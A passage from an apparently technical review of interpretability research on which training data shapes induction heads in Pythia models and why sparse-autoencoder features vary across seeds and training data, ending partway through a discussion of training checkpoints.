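To delete a sample, they masked its gradient, so it kept its place in the batch but did not contribute to the weight update. This left the order of the other data unchanged. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step, between 600 and 900 depending on the model. They used the original random seeds throughout and compared each run with one in which they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen samples.

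Deleting the highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction head in all four models, while deleting random samples had almost no effect. Duplicating the highest-scoring samples made the head form sooner than duplicating random ones did. The same experiments on previous-token heads gave the same result.

This is much better evidence than a list of plausible-looking texts, because the samples were chosen by their scores before the retraining and the random controls rule out that any deletion or insertion of this size would have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues also tested the head's effect on the output in Pythia-14M. They gave the model random patterns of the form "A B C … A B" and measured how much removing the head lowered the model's score for "C". The training runs ranked in the same order as for prefix matching, so the interventions had changed the head's copying as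 well as its attention.

### Repetitive text

The highest-scoring samples for the induction head in Pythia-14M are very repetitive. One is an XML file of colour settings with long encoded strings that are nearly the same for each colour. Another is a table of university courses that repeats the same long web address. Others are a LaTeX question about topological spaces, some computer code, and a meaningless text of "Aczg" repeated over and over.

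LaTeX samples also rank highly for SAE feature 9500, but probably for a different reason. Mathematical notation seems to matter for the feature, while an induction head can learn from any text with repeated sequences.

That induction heads learn from repetition could be guessed from what they do, so Chen and colleagues added a stricter control to the duplication experiment. They inserted text that matched the high-scoring samples in entropy, subject area, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The high-scoring samples still worked best, so selecting text by influence score was better than simply searching for short repetitions. The difference might still come from longer repeated strings, such as the web address.

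It's less clear that the gradients added anything to a ranking by activation, meaning how strongly the head responds to each text. A text full of repeated strings gives an induction head many chances to copy, so it would probably rank highly by activation. The controls don't include a ranking by activation, which would be a good test of whether the gradients were needed.

Among samples with positive estimated influence scores, the top 10% account for up to half of the total. Some samples have negative scores, meaning they are expected to hinder the head's development, but the positive scores add up to more.

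Chen and colleagues took the 100,000 samples that scored highest for one induction head in Pythia-14M (head 3 in layer 3) and scored them for every head in the model. The scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. Deleting or duplicating these samples also changed the other induction heads. The samples are training data for copying, which several heads learn, so it would be misleading to call them the origin of head 3 alone.

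### Synthetic examples

If the repetitive structure matters more than the content, made-up text with the same structure should work too. Chen and colleagues gave the top 2,000 samples for Pythia-14M to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked it to describe their structure and ignore their content. This produced around 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern to generate new texts.

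Inserting these texts raised the induction score at the end of the training interval in every model:

| Model | Source of the patterns | Texts inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | Pythia-14M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
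| Pythia-160M | Pythia-14M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | not stated | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

These gains are weak evidence of how strong the heads eventually become, because the interval ends around the time they finish forming. A head that forms sooner will score higher at that point even if a slower one later catches up.

The last two rows are odd because patterns from Pythia-160M did much worse in Pythia-160M than patterns from the smaller model. Chen and colleagues take these rows as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every scale, but if that were so, both sets of patterns should have worked about equally well. The quality of the extracted patterns may simply vary a lot.

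In Pythia-14M, synthetic texts worked better than natural high-scoring samples when the researchers inserted up to 50,000 texts. Natural samples worked better at 100,000, probably because 900 patterns don't provide enough variety for that many synthetic texts. Natural samples also worked better when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once.

### Does the data create the head or set its pace?

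Two results make it harder to say that the high-scoring samples caused the induction head. Models with deleted, duplicated or untouched data eventually had similar scores. When Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, the head's score still rose noticeably.

Their explanation is that almost all text pushes the model a little towards copying, and that the head forms once enough of this training has accumulated. High-scoring samples push harder, so the head forms sooner.

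A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a head needs 1,000 units of influence to form and an ordinary training step supplies one unit, half of it from the top tenth of the samples. The head then forms after 1,000 steps. Without the top tenth, each step supplies half a unit, and formation takes 2,000 steps. Without a random tenth, each step supplies 0.9 units, and it takes about 1,110 steps. Deleting the top samples causes a long delay and deleting random ones a short delay, but the head forms in every case. (Real influence doesn't add up this neatly.)

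The text that remains after the deletion still contains plenty of repetition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model could predict 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile by copying, because the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the same context. Even if every token in the top tenth of the samples were of this kind, about 24% of the tokens in the other nine tenths would be too. Names, phrases and technical terms recur in nearly every document. Ordinary text can therefore produce an induction head without the most repetitive samples.

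The masking result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a random 5% of the million samples for Pythia-14M still contains about 5,000 of the top 100,000, the same proportion as before. Each update then uses about 51 samples instead of 1,024, which makes it noisier but should leave its average direction unchanged. The result therefore shows that the head can develop on much less data, but not that it can develop without repetitive data.

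High-scoring samples occur evenly throughout the window, although the head forms quite suddenly. Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later steps, and these worked too. The even spread also surprised them, but it is to be expected because the Pile's documents are in random order, so any hundred steps should contain much the same mixture of text.

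Chen and colleagues deleted samples only inside the window, which also complicates the interpretation of the similar final scores. Later steps would have supplied new repetitive texts, which may have helped any head that caught up after the window. Pythia-14M had also trained on about a million ordinary samples before its window began.

### Training without the opportunity to copy

Testing whether a head can form without repetition requires removing repetition from all of the training data. Nearly every document contains some, so deleting whole documents would leave almost no data. Two groups of researchers have instead changed the weight of individual tokens in the training loss. Those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

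In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a two-layer model with 3 million weights. For each token in a large part of the training data, they estimated how counting that token slightly more in training would affect each head. They measured this effect as the change in how freely the head's weights could vary without raising the loss. One of the main patterns in these estimates linked repeated sequences to the induction heads. They then trained four new models at each of four settings, in which the tokens most closely tied to this pattern counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual.

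With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights using a method they call HAPAX, which leaves out the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying a repeated pair. Only one head in the HAPAX model reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the normally trained model. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was also 66% lower.

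They also ran a control that leaves out the same number of tokens, chosen at random, for the first 5,000 steps. At that point the three models could continue a repeated random sequence correctly this often:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens left out | 13.3% |

So losing almost a third of the training signal harms copying only if the lost part rewards copying. The main HAPAX results come from one random seed, but two further runs with slightly different settings showed similar trends.

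HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also penalizes copying. If the current token has occurred before, and the next token is one that followed it then, HAPAX leaves that prediction out. In all the remaining predictions, copying a repeated pair gives the wrong answer, so the model learns to avoid copying. This may be why 6 of its 10 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely, compared with 2 of 10 in the normal model. The experiment shows that training data can prevent working induction heads from forming, but it doesn't show what would happen if the data neither rewarded nor penalized copying.

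### How much repetition a head needs

There is good evidence that less repetition does more than delay the formation of induction heads, which is all the accumulation account predicts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text built from the statistics of real English. They controlled the text's frequency, which is how often a token that already had a successor appears again, and its reliability, which is how often the same successor then follows that token.

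Induction heads formed only when the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs were together high enough. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, repeated pairs complete about 3% of the tokens, and induction heads formed. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, they complete 9%, but no induction heads formed. Copying has to be right often enough to be a good strategy, however often pairs repeat. This might help explain why Chen and colleagues' matched text did worse than the high-scoring samples, since matching the repeated pairs doesn't necessarily match their reliability.

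Each of these models trained on a billion tokens. A head that hadn't formed by then might still have formed with more training, so part of the boundary could reflect a very long delay.

The pace also depends on things other than the choice of text. With natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict the number of training steps $U$ before an induction head starts to form from the number of texts in a batch, $B$, and the number of tokens in each text, $C$:

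$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Model size made no significant difference. The formula is only a rough guide to a particular head. For Pythia's settings it gives about 390 steps, but the score of the head that Chen and colleagues followed in Pythia-14M rose mostly after step 1,200. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of texts containing repeated pairs and kept $B$ and $C$ fixed, the starting point stayed about the same, but the score rose more steeply with more repetition. With too little repetition, the score didn't rise at all.

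Theory also supports the effect on speed. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) derived how repetition speeds up the learning of focused attention in a toy model. Their predictions matched how quickly an induction head emerged in a simple recall task.

### Are the samples "necessary" or "sufficient"?

Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude from the deletion experiment that the high-scoring samples are necessary for the head to develop, and from the duplication experiment that those samples are sufficient to drive it.

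The head still formed without the deleted samples, but later or more slowly. The samples were therefore necessary only for it to form as early as it did, which is a real but smaller causal effect. Someone who stopped training in the middle of the window would see a head in the ordinary model and hardly any head in the model trained without the samples, and could easily conclude that the samples had created it.

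Testing whether the high-scoring samples are sufficient to produce an induction head would require training a model on those samples alone. The duplication experiment added copies of them to a corpus that produces an induction head anyway. The run that masked 95% of the samples comes closest to a test of sufficiency, but the samples it kept were chosen at random.

Chen and colleagues' lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML is more careful. It describes controlling the circuits' "emergence rate", which the experiments support.

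It's easier to defend "necessary" for repetition as a whole, given the results of the token-weighting experiments. Aoyama and colleagues use the words in this way. They call some level of repeated pairs necessary and say that none of the properties they studied is sufficient alone. For example, no induction heads formed, by the prefix-matching measure, when each token was independent of the one before it, even at the highest frequency and reliability. (Other measures showed some partial copying in these models.)

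### Copying and learning from examples

Chen and colleagues also used their retrained models to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier input to improve its predictions. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. Deleting the samples that helped the induction head made in-context learning worse, and duplicating them made it better. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie the ability, though they admit hidden confounders are possible.

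One possible confounder is that changing the training data can affect the whole model, so more repetitive text could improve both the head and the rest of the model's use of context. The measure is also a problem, because Şahin and colleagues found that a very similar one mostly reflects copying. In normal training, that similar measure jumps suddenly, but the jump disappears when they count only tokens that the model can't predict by copying.

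Their HAPAX model could still learn from examples when the answer wasn't there to copy. In one kind of task, the prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with a new country. Across 34 tasks where the answer wasn't among the examples, the HAPAX model was right 22.1% of the time and the normal model 15.1%. When the answer could also appear among the examples, the figures were 19.5% and 20.6%. Induction heads may well explain much of what Chen and colleagues measured, but a model doesn't seem to need many strong ones to learn from examples when it can't copy the answer.

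### Effects through other parts of the model

MDA's scores for an induction head leave out any indirect effect a sample has on that head by training the previous-token head. Retraining measures this effect too, because masking a sample's gradient removes its influence on every weight in the model.

The scores and the retraining therefore measure different things. If deleting the top samples delays an induction head, some of the delay may come from a weaker previous-token head. The ranking may also have missed samples that affect the induction head only through earlier layers. One could look for them by deleting the samples that score highly for the previous-token head but not for the induction head, retraining, and then measuring the induction head.

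Other heads can also take over induction. In Pythia-14M, the interventions changed the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. Someone who measured only the first head might think the data had damaged the model's ability to copy, when that ability had partly moved to other heads. This is likely to matter more in larger models, which have more heads that could take over. It would be safer to measure all the induction heads together, along with the model's accuracy on repeated sequences.

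### The larger models

Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for induction heads in two open language models, OLMo-2 1B and 7B. The ranking took about 80 GPU-hours for the 1B model and 384 for the 7B model, compared with 11.6 for Pythia-14M. The top samples include alphabetical word lists, months with a number next to each, and a television series' episodes in order. These samples are still repetitive, but they often repeat a template with new content in each line. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition.

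Because of the cost, they did not retrain either model, so nobody knows whether deleting these samples would make the heads form later. The examples fit what one would expect of an induction head, but many texts with no special influence on it would fit too. A retraining test should be possible for at least the smaller model. Şahin and colleagues trained models of about that size from scratch, and induction heads form early enough that the test would need only a small part of a full training run.

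## Sparse-autoencoder features depend on two training sets

An attention head is part of the model, so only the model's training shapes it. An SAE feature also depends on the SAE's own training. A researcher trains the SAE after the model is finished and chooses the training texts, the dictionary size and the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

Write $D$ for the model's training data and $E$ for the SAE's. The activation of feature $k$ on an input $x$ is

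$$f_k(x)=g\big(w_k\cdot a(x;\theta)+b_k\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_k$ its bias. The model's data $D$ shaped the weights $\theta$ and therefore the activation vector $a(x;\theta)$. Given that model, the SAE's data $E$ and its seed determined $w_k$ and $b_k$.

So the question "what data caused this feature?" has two answers. One is the set of texts in $D$ that led the model to represent LaTeX in its activations. The other is the set of texts in $E$ that led the SAE to include this direction in its dictionary. The two sets need not overlap. Researchers have trained SAEs for Pythia models on the Pile, which the models themselves were trained on, but also on WikiText and a web collection called RedPajama.

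### Two SAEs for the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

To match features across the two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

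Only 42% of the features passed. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% passed. Among nine SAEs trained for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher between ReLU SAEs that penalise large activations than between TopK SAEs. Earlier work with smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported an overlap of more than 90%.

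Many of the unshared features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could pick out the texts that activate the feature with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to a few characters inside a longer word. This difference can't be traced to any document, because both SAEs were trained on the same model and the same data.

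This is a problem for retraining tests. Suppose someone trains Pythia-160M again without any court documents, fits a new SAE and finds no match for the Supreme Court feature. That wouldn't show that court documents had produced the feature, because 58% of features have no match even when the model hasn't changed. A fairer test would be to fit several SAEs to each model with different seeds, choose a feature that recurs in every SAE for the original model, and check whether it is missing from every SAE for the new one.

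A model may still have the information a feature represents even when that feature has no match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features often fail to recur, while the subspaces they span largely do recur. Two SAEs can divide the same region of activation space into different features.

### The features that matter most to the output

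One might hope that the unstable features are the unimportant ones. Delisle and Tan expected this too, and found the opposite at the very top of the ranking. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on each of ten models and ranked the features by how much the model's error rose when they set the feature to zero. In five of the models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia), only 5 to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred in a SAE with another seed, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. (The seed usually set the order of the data as well as the starting weights.)

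They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. These values cause 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reconstruct this component and can do so in many ways.

A small example shows why. Suppose the component is the vector $(10,0,0)$. One feature with direction $(1,0,0)$ and activation 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two features with directions $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$, each with an activation of about 8.3, also reconstruct it because their second entries cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,0,\,-0.8)$ instead. The cosine similarity between $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ is 0.36, so these features would not count as shared. A TopK SAE limits how many features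 are active but not how large their activations are, so its training does not favor any of these solutions if it has features to spare.

The example also suggests why such features look important. Setting the first feature of a pair to zero leaves the other's contribution, $(5,\,-6.7,\,0)$, which has a large error in a direction where the original had no component. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature outside the principal component, and in the four models where they tried this, it caused 88 to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature.

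Penalising large activations should favour the single feature, whose activation is 10, over the pair, whose activations add up to 16.7. With this penalty added for GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 features recurred, up from 6.4%. The partly aligned features became more numerous and still made up most of the top 50, but they recurred far more often, so the penalty didn't simply replace them with one aligned feature.

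Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. Across all the affected models, the recurrence rate of the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The rate for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68%, so the remedy stabilizes the top-ranked features but not the dictionary as a whole. The two Gemma models they tested had stable top features from the start.

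Researchers often choose features to study by their effect on the output. For a TopK SAE on one of the five models, this would usually pick a feature that an SAE trained with another seed would not have learned. The model's training data may explain why the principal component is so large, but it can't explain why the SAE reconstructed it with these particular features.

### How the SAE's own data changes the dictionary

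The amount of text the SAE sees also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used much the same pairing method and the same threshold of 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Type of SAE | Tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared with the reference |
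|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch.)

Good reconstruction needed much less data. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference SAE did, although most of their features still differed from its features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a particular feature would still appear if the SAE's training data changed.

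In one of three published pairs, a feature in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to LaTeX code, variable subscripts and mathematical formatting. Their similarity was below 0.2, so they can hardly be called the same feature, but both are number 2782 in their dictionaries. The two features in another pair also share a number. These matches would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case the seed can't explain why the features differ.

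The amount of data may not account for all of the effect either. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true for runs on 5 million and 500 million tokens. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the effect could come from shorter training, which would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap.

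How often something occurs in the SAE's training data probably also affects whether the SAE learns a feature for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A model could therefore have a direction for LaTeX that the SAE doesn't learn because the SAE's training data contains too little LaTeX.

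Frequency can't be the whole story. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types almost none.

### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

To separate the effects of the two training sets, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the language model's training and trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Some models had their original starting weights, saved before any training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The SAEs were trained as usual, on 100 million tokens of RedPajama.

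For 100 features in each SAE, a language model wrote a description of the feature from example texts. It then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scored close to chance.

The control helps explain the result. In an ordinary random network, the word "lion" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An SAE can then learn a feature that responds to "lion", and its top examples will be coherent. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model had learned something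 more abstract.

Language may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may add such structure themselves. Toy models show that both are possible but don't show which is responsible.

The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its present title makes a narrower claim about the scores, which seems right because the features themselves differed. Two earlier results also count against the broader claim. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores separated trained one-layer language models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap between trained and random models was also larger in their own smallest models and narrowed with size, and that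 useful concepts in chess may not be sparse the way words are.

A later experiment randomized the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values, or with a limit on how far the decoder directions could move. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and making targeted edits. The limit on movement was fairly loose, because decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, which left 36% of their squared length free to change. Still, the result fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT also had coherent top sentences.

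Coherent examples can therefore appear even when the model is untrained, or when much of the SAE is. Anyone crediting a feature to the model's training data should first check that the feature is absent from an untrained model. This is fairly easy for Pythia because EleutherAI published the starting weights, so one could fit an SAE to the untrained model and look for a feature that responds to LaTeX. Pythia-70M is one of the small models whose random versions scored noticeably lower, so the concern is less serious for feature 9500 than it would be for a feature of Pythia-6.9B.

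Feature 31939, the other SAE feature that Chen and colleagues present, is a more likely candidate. Its highest-scoring training texts include lists of arithmetic exercises and entries from a book's index, which have line breaks in common. A line break is often a single token, and an SAE can find features that respond to a single token even in a random network.

### Which weights the gradient covers

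Chen and colleagues offer these two lists of training texts as a sign that their method works beyond attention heads, where they had tested it by retraining. What the lists can mean depends on which weights the calculation covered. For an attention head, these were weights of the model, but for an SAE feature, the table that sets out their framework specifies the feature's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the SAE.

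If Chen and colleagues followed that table for features 9500 and 31939, the scores can't show which texts Pythia-70M learned about LaTeX from, because the calculation holds the model fixed. The meaning of the scores depends on the training loss, which they don't specify for these features.

Suppose it was the SAE's reconstruction error. Take one token of a training text, with activation vector $a$ and reconstruction error $r=a-\hat a$, and let $w$ and $d$ be the feature's encoder and decoder directions. If the feature is active on this token, the gradient of the loss $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ with respect to $w$ is $-(d\cdot r)\,a$. If the feature is inactive, the gradient is zero. On a probe token with activation vector $a'$, where the feature is active, the gradient of its activation with respect to $w$ is simply $a'$. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, as before, gives

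$$\text{score}=(d\cdot r)\,(a\cdot a').$$

The first factor is positive if the SAE's reconstruction of the training token is too small along the feature's direction. The second is large if the training token and the probe token have similar activation vectors. The score therefore estimates how much one more training step on this text would strengthen the feature in the dictionary, which is a sensible answer to the question about $E$.

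As with the inactive neuron discussed earlier, a text on which the feature is never active scores zero, even with the full Hessian. The calculation can therefore only reorder the texts that activate the feature, which helps explain why the top samples for feature 9500 look so much like a list of maximally activating examples.

If the loss was the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token, every score would be zero, because the SAE only reads the activations and doesn't affect that error. The scores could be nonzero only if the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations while the model ran. They would then describe how to tune the SAE for next-token prediction, which is neither how Pythia-70M learned nor how researchers usually train an SAE.

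To study $D$, one has to do the reverse and freeze the SAE, as in the earlier procedure for feature 9500. Chen and colleagues' general formula allows this, and *Concept Influence* does it for fine-tuning data.

| | Gradient through the SAE | Gradient through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model | The SAE |
| Training loss | Reconstruction error | Next-token error |
| Texts to score | The SAE's training data | The model's training data |
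| Texts that don't activate the feature | Always score zero | Can have any score |
| Direct test | Train the SAE again | Train the model again |

The second column takes the direction $w$ as given and estimates which texts made the model's activations stronger along it. Even if the SAE included that direction only because of the seed, the scores will still rank the texts, and the top of the ranking may look sensible. The column also leaves out how a text in $D$ affects the SAE itself, since a slightly different model would lead to a slightly different SAE.

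### An attempt with Gemma-2-2B

One short project, completed in about twenty hours and not peer reviewed, applied influence functions to an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. The SAE has 16,384 features and reads the activations of an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. The author computed gradients only for the SAE's weights, so the project measured the influence of the SAE's training data rather than the model's. The author assumed this was the Pile and scored 10,000 documents from it.

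Across 20 features, the 200 documents with the most influence on a feature and the 200 with the highest activation had an average Jaccard index of 0.468. This index is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either. A value of 0.468 corresponds to about 128 shared documents, compared with about four expected by chance.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The author chose the probe texts from the maximally activating examples, and acknowledges that this lets activation affect the influence scores. The notes also describe an early version that used the sum of the squared feature activations instead of the SAE's reconstruction error. The gradient of that sum grows with the activation, so some overlap was almost guaranteed. And by the argument above, texts that don't activate a feature could hardly have made the influence list anyway.

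The more original part is about feature splitting, in which one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several specific ones in a larger dictionary. The author took 50 pairs of features, half very similar and half random, and asked which of 1,000 documents would make their decoder directions more alike. This avoids the leak, because the angle between two decoder directions doesn't depend on any probe text.

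The idea was that a document would push two features together if both responded to the same tokens in it, and apart if they responded to different ones. One pair, a feature for statistical analysis and another for mathematical expressions, fits this. Both responded to double hyphens in the document that pushed them together most, and to different tokens in the document that pushed them apart most. But the write-up's test across the pairs found no evidence for the idea, although its opening summary presents it as a finding. The random pairs showed no clear pattern either. Nobody retrained the SAE without any of these documents, so it is unknown whether they contributed to the splitting.

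### Retraining only the SAE

It is much easier to test how the SAE's training data affects a feature than how the model's does. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. A researcher with a list of texts thought to influence an SAE feature could therefore delete them and retrain the SAE with the same seed, then compare it with an SAE retrained after deleting the same number of random texts on which the feature is equally active.

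The test suggested earlier for feature 9500, which compares Pythia-70M trained with and without LaTeX documents, could also vary the SAE's data. For each model, some SAEs would be trained on text that includes LaTeX and some on text that doesn't, with several seeds for every combination. If SAEs trained with LaTeX found a LaTeX feature even in the model trained without it, then the model didn't need those documents for such a feature to be possible. If the feature appeared only in the model trained with LaTeX, this would be good evidence that the model's data mattered. And if it disappeared from both models whenever the SAE's text lacked LaTeX, the SAE's data would be necessary too.

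## Evidence from training checkpoints and from how often a concept occurs

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model again for every feature they want to explain. Studying an existing training run takes much less compute. They can follow features through the model's saved checkpoints, or compare what the model learned with how often the relevant words occur in its training data, though neither approach scores individual documents.

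### One dictionary for many checkpoints

One way to find out when feature 9500 appeared in Pythia-70M is to use a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this method because fitting a separate SAE to each checkpoint would require matching features across dictionaries, which is unreliable even for a single model.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder computes

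$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=W^t_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^t,$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has a single activation on a given token for all checkpoints, but its direction, a column of $W^t_{\text{dec}}$, can differ between checkpoints. The length of this column indicates how strongly the feature is present. Training penalises large values of the activation times this length, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations.

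To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. The correlation between the classifiers' error and the column's length averaged −0.87, so the length seems to track how easily one can read the feature from the model.

Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. (Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing can't be much more exact.) Until then, the model seems to have learned mainly how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss came close to the lowest value possible using only these statistics.

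More complex features tended to reach their peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from their top activating examples, and the ratings correlated weakly (0.31) with the time of the peak. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared two or three checkpoints at a time, also found that detectors for specific tokens were replaced by more abstract grammatical features, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

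### What a feature's date can rule out

Knowing when a feature appeared rules out some of the training data as its origin. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so if a feature is present at step 1,000, the remaining 99.3% of training can't have made it appear, though it may have strengthened or changed the feature.

Knowing when a feature first appears is little help in identifying which of the earlier texts produced it. The Pile is in random order, so the first thousand steps contain LaTeX, French and legal opinions in roughly the usual proportions. If a LaTeX feature and a French feature both appear around step 1,000, the timing doesn't link either one to its own kind of text. Timing would be more informative if a developer introduced one kind of text partway through training and compared the result with a run without it.

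The order in which features appear can suggest that one depends on another. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But induction heads in the smaller Pythia models form within about 2,000 steps, and Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on when they start to form. So an induction feature may appear long after the heads expected to produce it.

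A crosscoder also can't fully show how a feature's meaning changed. The feature's activation on a text combines information from all the checkpoints, so its top examples don't show what it responded to at a single checkpoint, such as step 1,000. If a direction first responded to every backslash and later only to LaTeX, the crosscoder might represent it as two features, one fading as the other grows.

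### When training acts on a concept

Even an exact date for a feature's appearance would only show when it became detectable, and the training that produced it could have started earlier or continued for much longer. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate when a concept is detectable from when training produces it by measuring when the loss is sensitive to the concept's directions.

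They studied 12 properties of text, such as part of speech and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For each property, they fitted a linear probe and took its directions $U$ as the concept. They then calculated the share of the loss gradient that lies along those directions,

$$\pi=\frac{\sum\|U^{\top}g\|^2}{\sum\|g\|^2},$$

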